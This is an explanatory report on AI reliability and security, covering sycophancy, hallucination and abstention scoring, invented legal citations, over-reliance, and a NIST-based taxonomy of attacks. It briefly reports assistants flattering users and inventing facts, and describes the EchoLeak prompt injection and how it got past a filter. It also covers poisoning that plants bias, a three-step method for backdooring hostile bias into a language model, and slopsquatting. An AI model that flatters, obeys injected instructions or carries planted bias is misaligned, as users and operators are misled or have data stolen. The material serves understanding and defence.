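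Assistants also tend to go along with a user's mistaken belief, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that suggesting a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. They traced this partly to post-training on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

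Newer assistants do better, at least on well-known falsehoods. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test doesn't show how chatbots handle a customer's private misunderstanding about a loan, which no news site has debunked.

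### Why guessing pays

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of its training text. Rules of spelling recur millions of times, so the model learns them. A birthday follows no rule, and a model that has never seen it can only produce something that looks like a birthday. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Their imagined test for judging is half true statements and half random errors. They count the model as judging a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is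 the number of valid statements, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and assigns equal probability to 365 dates. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid and is wrong on the half of the test items that are true. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate for generated answers of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. This agrees with the chance that a random date is wrong, which is 364 in 365.

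The theory also predicts a minimum rate of hallucination after pretraining for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. This rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number that appear once indicates how many are missing. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

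Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for a blank. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, with a one-in-five chance each time, and scores 76 with 24 wrong answers. Developers who choose models by accuracy will prefer the one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

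Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 60 per cent it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so a blank is better. The guesser in the example now scores 76 − 3 × 24 = 4, and the cautious model still has its 70. With *t* = 0 a wrong answer costs nothing, and any guess with some chance of success beats a blank.

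Stating how confident a model must be before it answers lets it be more cautious when errors would do more harm. A wrong guess about an acronym does little damage, while a wrong guess about a lift's load limit could kill somebody.

In the *Nature* version, the team also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answer every question twice and abstain if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. This simple precaution reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

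### Objections, and what researchers have tried

The theory is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, but models make other kinds of error too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that they also reproduce common human misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this source of error, but their proofs assume training text without falsehoods. Abstention also depends on calibration, because a penalty does little to stop a model from answering when it is confidently wrong. If a model estimates a 95 per cent chance of being right and the real chance is 40 per cent, it will answer at *t* = 0.75 and lose 1.4 points on average.

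*Innovation* (2026) identifies a problem with Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version of the theory. That version defines a fact as whatever belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

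OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, though some researchers consider hallucination inevitable. The paper gives the example of a program that answers questions using a stored set of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as an assistant.

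So far, models are bad at following a stated threshold. Moon reports that the four models in the *Nature* study abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that never answered. In another experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained too often, declining 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent.

Moon's own experiment used 1,000 short factual questions and twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line to the prompt that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models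 barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct. They were responding to the wording, so a high rate of abstention doesn't show that a model takes into account how likely it is to be right.

Moon also had software outside the model make the decision by comparing the model's adjusted confidence with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this beat the "I abstain" line, but only when Moon had adjusted the confidence scores on the same set of questions. At 0.75, it did worse than the line when the adjustment came from a different set. Other researchers have trained models with the threshold in the prompt, but it had little or no effect on the models' decisions. Separate models, each trained for a single penalty, did better. One such model may be enough for a bank with one purpose and a known cost of error.

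### Error rates in 2026

The most current figures for questions that test memory come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 per cent.

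Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right. This is easy to misread. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of about 57 per cent (12/21), although only 12 per cent of all its responses were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters and can't have memorised much, so it presumably declines most questions. A low hallucination rate is therefore only useful alongside the model's accuracy.

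These scores have risen fast. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 the best accuracy was 57 per cent and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 per cent. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 understates the improvement. The trend fits the claim that penalties for errors change what developers build, but the models also know more than they did, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

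Models show a different weakness on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get simple tasks right every time, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked each model every question six times. They then calculated how often a model would be right on a single attempt, on four attempts in a row at the same question, and on all 16 attempts at a family (four per question).

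| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on four attempts at one question | Right on all 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly vary when the same question is repeated, and most of its drop in performance appears when the question changes slightly. Among the twelve best models, when a group of four versions of a question produced any failures, they were usually limited to one version. A developer who tests an assistant with only one version of each question could easily miss these failures.

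The team kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the figures are not everyday error rates. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the families' original questions correctly. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so a bank's assistant would be more likely to make a mistake with a scanned payslip than with a typed question.

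Models also have trouble recognising when information is missing. In *HalluWorld* (2026), the right answer to some questions about long computer logs was "cannot determine". The best models, including GPT-5.5, got about a quarter of these wrong, though they were nearly perfect at reading values that were in the log. Similarly, models sometimes give programmers the names of software packages that do not exist, and attackers can exploit these names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned.

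The largest test of answers to news questions is an older study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers.

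That figure includes answers with sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading reference, as well as false ones. Sourcing problems affected 31 per cent of answers, and the EBU reported major accuracy issues in 20 per cent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The BBC had run a smaller study earlier in 2025, and the share of answers to its own questions with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in that study to 37 per cent in the later one. The reviewers may have been stricter because their employers compete with the assistants for audiences.

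The 2025 study does not seem to have been repeated. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still quoted the 2025 figures, which describe products that have changed a great deal since. It also cited a survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news.

### Invented cases and a promised refund

The best-documented harm from hallucination has been in courts, where opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations in filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers in New York cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

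Two years later, the High Court in London dealt with a claim for tens of millions of pounds against Qatar National Bank. The claimant's side had cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects court decisions about material invented by AI, had listed more than 500 worldwide by the end of 2025. His list includes only cases in which someone noticed the problem, so it can't show how often lawyers file invented citations.

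Air Canada's chatbot made a mistake similar to the bank's wrong fee. It told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the argument that he should have checked one part of the website against another. The conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably wasn't a large language model, but any program that gives customers wrong information can cause this harm.

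### Why people accept wrong answers

People often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one by reading it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4. The spreadsheets pointed to one conclusion, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. Consultants working without AI found the right answer 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent for those who were also trained to use it. Graders rated the reports written with AI more highly, even when the recommendation was wrong. Current models might well solve that problem, but the experiment shows that skilled people will accept a fluent wrong answer to a problem they could have solved themselves. This is *over-reliance*, accepting a system's output when one's own judgement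 or a check would have done better.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

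Checking also takes effort and seldom finds an error. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 answers, a user who checks every answer finds 49 correct ones for each error, and checking becomes even less rewarding as models improve. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links it provides. The real share may be lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence.

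An assistant that expresses doubt can reduce over-reliance. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) by asking 404 people medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Participants still accepted some of the wrong answers. The method also works only if the assistant expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong, and a poorly calibrated assistant will sound sure of some wrong answers.

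## What makes a failure a security failure?

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI security from safety by whether the harm is intended. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety, in their sense, covers only unintended harm. The applicant who hid white text in a payslip intended the leak, so it was a security failure. The wrong fee quoted by the bank's assistant and the uneven referrals were unintended, so they are safety problems.

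A security problem needs an asset and a vulnerability as well as an adversary. The asset can be data such as the customer files, the model itself, or the computers it runs on. The adversary can be one of the bank's own employees. An assistant with the same weakness but no access to customer files could not have leaked a balance.

### Line noise and forgery

Lin and colleagues explain the distinction with an example. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may garble some characters, so she adds a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares his result with hers.

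A toy checksum is the last digit of the sum of all the digits in a message. In "Pay 250 to account 4417" the digits add up to 23, so the checksum is 3. If noise turns 250 into 260, the sum is 24, and Bob sees that 4 doesn't match 3. Real checksums are much better, and a good 32-bit one misses only about one random garbling in 4.3 billion.

Now suppose Eve intercepts the message and changes 250 to 950. The digits add up to 30, so she replaces the checksum with 0, and Bob's check passes. A longer checksum wouldn't help, because Eve can apply any public rule as easily as Alice can. Alice needs a rule that also depends on a secret key, which she shares only with Bob. She sends the message *m* with a *message authentication code*, MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is the key, instead of the checksum CRC(*m*). Eve may know the rule, but without *k* she can only guess the code. If the code has 128 bits,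 a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

A checksum that misses only one in 4.3 billion errors caused by random noise can miss every error introduced by an attacker, because an attacker, unlike noise, can adapt to the checksum.

AI developers have no equivalent of the secret key. Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Authentication also solves only part of the bank's problem. A digital signature could prove that a payslip came from a particular employer, but not that its text is harmless.

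### Average loss and worst loss

The same contrast has a mathematical form. Let ℓ(*x*) be the loss from an input *x*, for example 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary customer sends *x*, then

average loss = the sum of *P*(*x*) × ℓ(*x*) over all inputs.

Reliability concerns this average. The measures of bias are mostly averages as well, calculated separately for each group. An adversary, however, picks an input instead of drawing one at random. If *A* is the set of inputs that the adversary can send, security concerns

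worst loss = the largest ℓ(*x*) for any *x* in *A*.

Suppose one input in 100,000 makes the bank's assistant reveal another customer's balance. If customers send 10,000 questions a day, this happens once every ten days on average. An attacker who tries inputs at random needs about 100,000 attempts to find one that works, which takes 28 hours at one attempt per second. If the attacker then sends that input 100 times a day, traffic grows by 1 per cent, but failures increase about a thousandfold, from one every ten days to 100 a day.

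Making the assistant ten times more reliable would cut chance failures to one every 100 days. It would also make a random search take ten times longer, but once the attacker found a failing input, it would still work every time. Real attackers seldom search at random, because they can watch how the system responds and adjust, or develop an attack on a freely available model and try it on the bank's. The bank can slow the search by limiting each customer's questions. With a limit of 100 a day, a random search from one account would take nearly three years.

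Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the bank tests the assistant on 10,000 typical questions, there is a 90 per cent chance that none triggers the leak. The test would correctly show that failures are rare, but not how easily somebody could cause one.

For images, researchers often combine the average and the worst case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues take ordinary images, let an adversary make the most damaging change to each one within a fixed limit, and average the losses. The limit matters as much as the score, since a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may fail when somebody puts a sticker on the object.

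Improving a system's worst-case performance can reduce its average performance. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to do poorly on fairness and robustness to attack, while those optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They recommend that researchers measure all three properties together when they propose a new defence.

### The attacks in NIST's taxonomy

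AI shares some security risks with other software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. NIST's *AI Research* explains that existing security guidance doesn't fully cover attacks that exploit how a model learns from data. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their classification leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

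| Attack | What the attacker controls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | A slightly altered input gets the wrong classification, such as a stop sign that the model labels as a speed limit sign |
| Poisoning | Some of the training data, or the model itself | The model performs badly in general, or only on chosen cases, or only when a secret trigger appears |
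| Privacy attack | Often only the questions sent to the model | The attacker learns about the training data, the model's inner workings or private files it can open |
| Misuse | Usually the questions sent to the model | The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions and obtains forbidden material, which people call a *jailbreak* |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's |

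The rows overlap because some describe a method and others a goal. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data, distort an answer, block a service or enable misuse. NIST distinguishes *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker is the system's user, from *indirect* prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions in a web page or document. The payslip trick has features of both, since the applicant was the assistant's user but hid the instruction in a file.

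Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to a decades-old weakness in databases, in which text typed into a form runs as a command.

Poisoning requires some control over training, so it is harder to carry out, but it has happened. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after release because Twitter users had taught it to post abuse. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever people sent them. Models that learn from the web only once, before release, are also vulnerable to poisoning. Publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed sites and replace their content.

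Privacy attacks can do harm without revealing a full record. In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker finds out only whether a certain person's data was in the training set. If the model was trained on data from patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical defence, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a model's outputs. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't stop people from copying the model.

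The attacker's knowledge also affects how to interpret a test. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can usually only send inputs and see the results. Black-box attacks are more practical, but white-box tests come closer to measuring the worst case. A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it may soon fail.

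The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, which it describes as an early field of research. An agent feeds the results of each step back into the model, so an injected instruction can lead it to run code or send files to a stranger. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks against agents and gives them their own index. The public can comment until 18 December 2026.

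### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's documents. An outsider could use the flaw to obtain confidential data by sending an employee one email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything.

The email contained instructions that looked like ordinary text for the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with internal files. Copilot followed the instructions and put information from the files into a web address in its reply. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, as it does when it loads a picture, which sent the information to the outsider. Microsoft had a filter against injected instructions, but the researchers found wording that got past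 it.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected.

A reliability test would almost certainly have missed EchoLeak, because honest colleagues don't write emails that combine these instructions with an address for the stolen data. The average loss over ordinary mail was therefore practically zero. The flaw also depended on several parts of the product working as intended. The search found a relevant email, the model followed instructions and the browser loaded a picture.

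Microsoft closed this route, but the weakness remains. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that during 2025 prompt injection went from an academic subject to a recurring cause of real incidents. Since no current defence stops every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems assuming that some will succeed. For example, a developer can use separate models with different permissions, so that the model that reads strangers' emails can't open confidential files.

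### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof about *guardrails*, the filters and rules meant to stop a system from accepting forbidden requests or producing forbidden material. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, gives the full argument. It adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

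The proof treats guardrails as a *checker*, a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, if prompts can have any length. Given any forbidden prompt, an attacker can make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
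3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms one, and outputs that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits. For *n* = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits.
4. For large *n*, the search program is much shorter than *n* bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the confirmed statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm any of these true statements.

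The theorem alone isn't enough to support Vassilev's conclusion that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails. The statements that the checker can't confirm are about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to judge whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that refuses every request would also stop every attack, but it would be useless. The conclusion therefore also assumes that the system must accept a wide range of honest requests that are hard to tell from harmful ones.

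Vassilev also extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of forbidden prompts is then finite, so a complete list could exist in principle, but nobody could compile it. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. This number and the long record of successful attacks support the practical case against relying on fixed guardrails at least as much as Gödel's logic does.

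Passing a test therefore shows only that a system can resist the attacks in that test. NIST recommends replacing "one and done" testing with continuous work in three parts. Red teams, groups who deliberately try to make the system fail, keep looking for new adversarial prompts. Developers update the guardrails against each prompt the red teams find. Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which the proof doesn't rule out because it gives no method for finding a prompt that works.

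One-time tests of reliability go out of date too, for example when the bank changes its prices. But customers don't study the bank's test results to find a question the tests left out, as an attacker might. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very strong until somebody tries an attack their inventors hadn't foreseen. They therefore want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

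### When nobody knows the motive

The definition by Lin and colleagues depends on intent, which investigators often can't observe. Suppose the bank finds that its assistant revealed a balance after reading a payslip with a hidden line of text. A thief may have written the line, or a payroll company may have left in an instruction meant for its own software. The file and the assistant's log could look the same in both cases, and the bank has to fix the flaw either way. NIST's November report on managing AI incidents lists evidence collection among the areas that need more work.

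Guardrails have a similar problem. In an example from Vassilev, someone asks how people break the encryption banks use. The person could be a historian, a student of cryptography or a criminal, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

The people known to have exploited the EchoLeak flaw were researchers who wanted Microsoft to fix it, so they don't fit Lin and colleagues' description of adversaries as malicious. The definition need only require that an adversary deliberately tries to make the system fail, whatever the reason.

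The definition also conflicts with established usage. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses "safety" broadly and, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, defines security narrowly as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks. If somebody talks a chatbot into writing malware, the result would count as malicious use under the report's scheme, and therefore as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure, because the person deliberately got around the chatbot's restrictions. By their account, early work on "AI safety" was about protecting humanity from very powerful future systems, and the term broadened as people recognised more kinds of harm.

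Qi and colleagues found that some researchers treat resistance to attack as part of safety while others keep the two apart. They argue that organisations should manage both safety and security risks explicitly, whatever they call them. Lin and colleagues agree, and they accept the broad sense of "safety" in public debate, but they want narrower terms for technical work because the two kinds of problem need different tools, such as a checksum for accidental errors and a secret key for deliberate tampering. They also acknowledge that one kind can cause the other. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, and a predictable bias can help someone spread disinformation.

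Khlaaf warns against borrowing tools from other fields without their assumptions. Engineers often assess hardware using failure rates, because parts wear out or break at random and engineers can estimate how often from past failures. Software fails systematically, which means each failure has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or a similar factor. The imagined leak on one input in 100,000 looks random to the bank only because customers' questions arrive unpredictably, but someone who knows the cause can trigger it at will.

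Khlaaf has a similar objection to borrowing methods from security. *Threat modelling* means working out who might attack a system and how, so as to protect the system from its surroundings. It is less suited to finding harm that the system does to others. A team that asks only how outsiders could attack the loan assistant has no reason to count referrals by ethnic group. For such harms, she recommends methods from safety engineering, which start from a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. One of her examples is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. The analysis applies whether or not anyone intended the harm.

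### Defining security by threat model

One alternative is to define security failures by a threat model instead of a motive. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. A failure is then a security failure if someone who fits the description could cause it on purpose, whether or not anyone has. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by much the same elements, though it doesn't propose them as a way to define security failures.

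The bank could specify that its assistant should withstand an applicant who has no inside knowledge, can upload documents and ask 100 questions a day, and wants other customers' data. The leak through the payslip is then a security failure even if the payroll company wrote the hidden line by mistake, because an applicant could have written it. EchoLeak was a security failure before anybody exploited it, since any outsider could send the email. The bank can also test its assistant against such an applicant before a real attack happens, and report how often the test attacks succeed.

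This definition keeps the most useful part of intent. Lin and colleagues separate noise from forgery because a forger adapts to the defence, and a designer can plan for an adaptive opponent without knowing whether one exists. The uneven referrals still don't count as a security failure as long as nobody in the threat model can cause them.

It is hard to decide whom to include in the threat model. If the bank considers only applicants, it may overlook an employee who can alter the training data. If it considers everyone with any goal, nearly every error becomes a security failure, because somebody might profit from it. For example, a customer could keep rephrasing a question about repayment until the assistant promises that there is no charge, and then hold the bank to that promise. Drawing the boundary still requires judgement, but the bank can write down its threat model in advance and let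 others criticise it, which it can't do with a stranger's motives. Motive still matters after a leak, when the bank has to decide whether to call the police or the payroll company.

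## Which failures fall on both sides of the line?

The bank's leaked balance is a security failure and its uneven referrals are not, whether one defines security failures by intent or by a threat model. Failures are harder to classify when an attacker tries to make a system biased, or when an attacker can exploit an ordinary error. The label matters because it often determines who investigates and what they try to fix.

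### Bias as the goal of an attack

Suppose a clerk at the bank dislikes one ethnic group and marks some of its repaid loans as defaults. The next version of the model learns from these records and refers fewer applicants from that group. The referral figures could look just like those produced by decades of biased lending.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out this kind of attack on a model that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They took a public set of 26,684 images, chose a group of patients by sex or age, and changed the labels of some of that group's pneumonia cases to "no finding". They didn't change the images or the test data. When they changed three quarters of the labels for women with pneumonia, the model missed significantly more sick women, but its overall performance didn't change significantly. The bias also appeared when they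 tested the model on images from two other collections.

Comparing groups doesn't always reveal such an attack. When the attack changed half of the labels for patients aged 20 or under, the model missed a smaller share of pneumonia cases in this group than among all patients, by about 4 percentage points. When it changed three quarters of them, the share was about 5 points larger. Somewhere in between, the two shares are equal, so an auditor would find no gap even though the attack had made the model worse for young patients. To notice the damage, the auditor would need to compare the model with an earlier version or with one trained on clean labels.

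An attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals either. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), an early study, showed that attackers can design the false records on a substitute model and then use them against the target.

Some attacks reduce a model's accuracy more than others. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) added false records to three datasets, on credit, drug use and reoffending. Each false record paired a member of the favoured sex with a good outcome, or a member of the other sex with a bad one. They mostly copied the details of people for whom the model had predicted the opposite outcome, since those records push it furthest towards predicting from sex alone. They also proved that, with enough such records, naive Bayes, a simple kind of model, will base its predictions only on a person's group.

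When the false records were as numerous as the real ones, this attack lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 percentage points, and most operators would notice a loss near the top of that range. An older attack that Chan and Tong ran for comparison was harder to notice. In one test on the COMPAS data, it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but widened the larger of the gaps between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates by 34 points. Few real attackers could supply half of a bank's training records, so these figures show what is possible more than what is likely.

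The attacker can also be the company that builds the model. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, consider a developer who gives away a language model that is hostile to a chosen politician or company and otherwise normal. One method starts with ordinary questions about the target:

1. The developer adds an instruction to be negative and collects another model's answers.
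2. The developer deletes the instruction, which leaves ordinary questions with hostile answers.
3. The new model learns from these pairs and becomes hostile whenever the subject comes up.

In more than 1,000 evaluations, such attacks mostly left general performance intact, and they produced hostility more easily than praise. The defences that Das and colleagues tried could weaken the bias, but they either made the model much worse in general or required a lot of extra computing. Nobody breaks into the developer's systems in this scenario, so a bank that downloads the model needs a threat model that treats the developer as a possible adversary.

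Planted bias is a security failure by either definition, because somebody tampered with the system's behaviour, and the harm is still harmful bias. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) connects security and bias by treating fairness as a property that suffers when confidentiality, integrity or availability fails. This fits the clerk's false labels, but the bank's original referral gap arose without any such breach.

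The bank needs both kinds of remedy. Limiting who can change labels and logging each change would deter the clerk, but it wouldn't correct records that honest staff filled in after biased decisions. Counting errors by group can reveal either problem, but not which one it is.

### Invented package names

Programmers build software partly from *packages*, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Usually the programmer gets an error message and loses a few minutes.

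An attacker can exploit this mistake through *slopsquatting*. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes which packages it invents, and registers a malicious package under one of those names. When the model later suggests that name to a programmer who tries to install it, the installation succeeds and the malicious code runs. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

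Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for openly available models. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers asked a question ten more times, 43 per cent of the invented names came back every time. An attacker needs names that recur, because a name that a model invents only once won't trap anyone.

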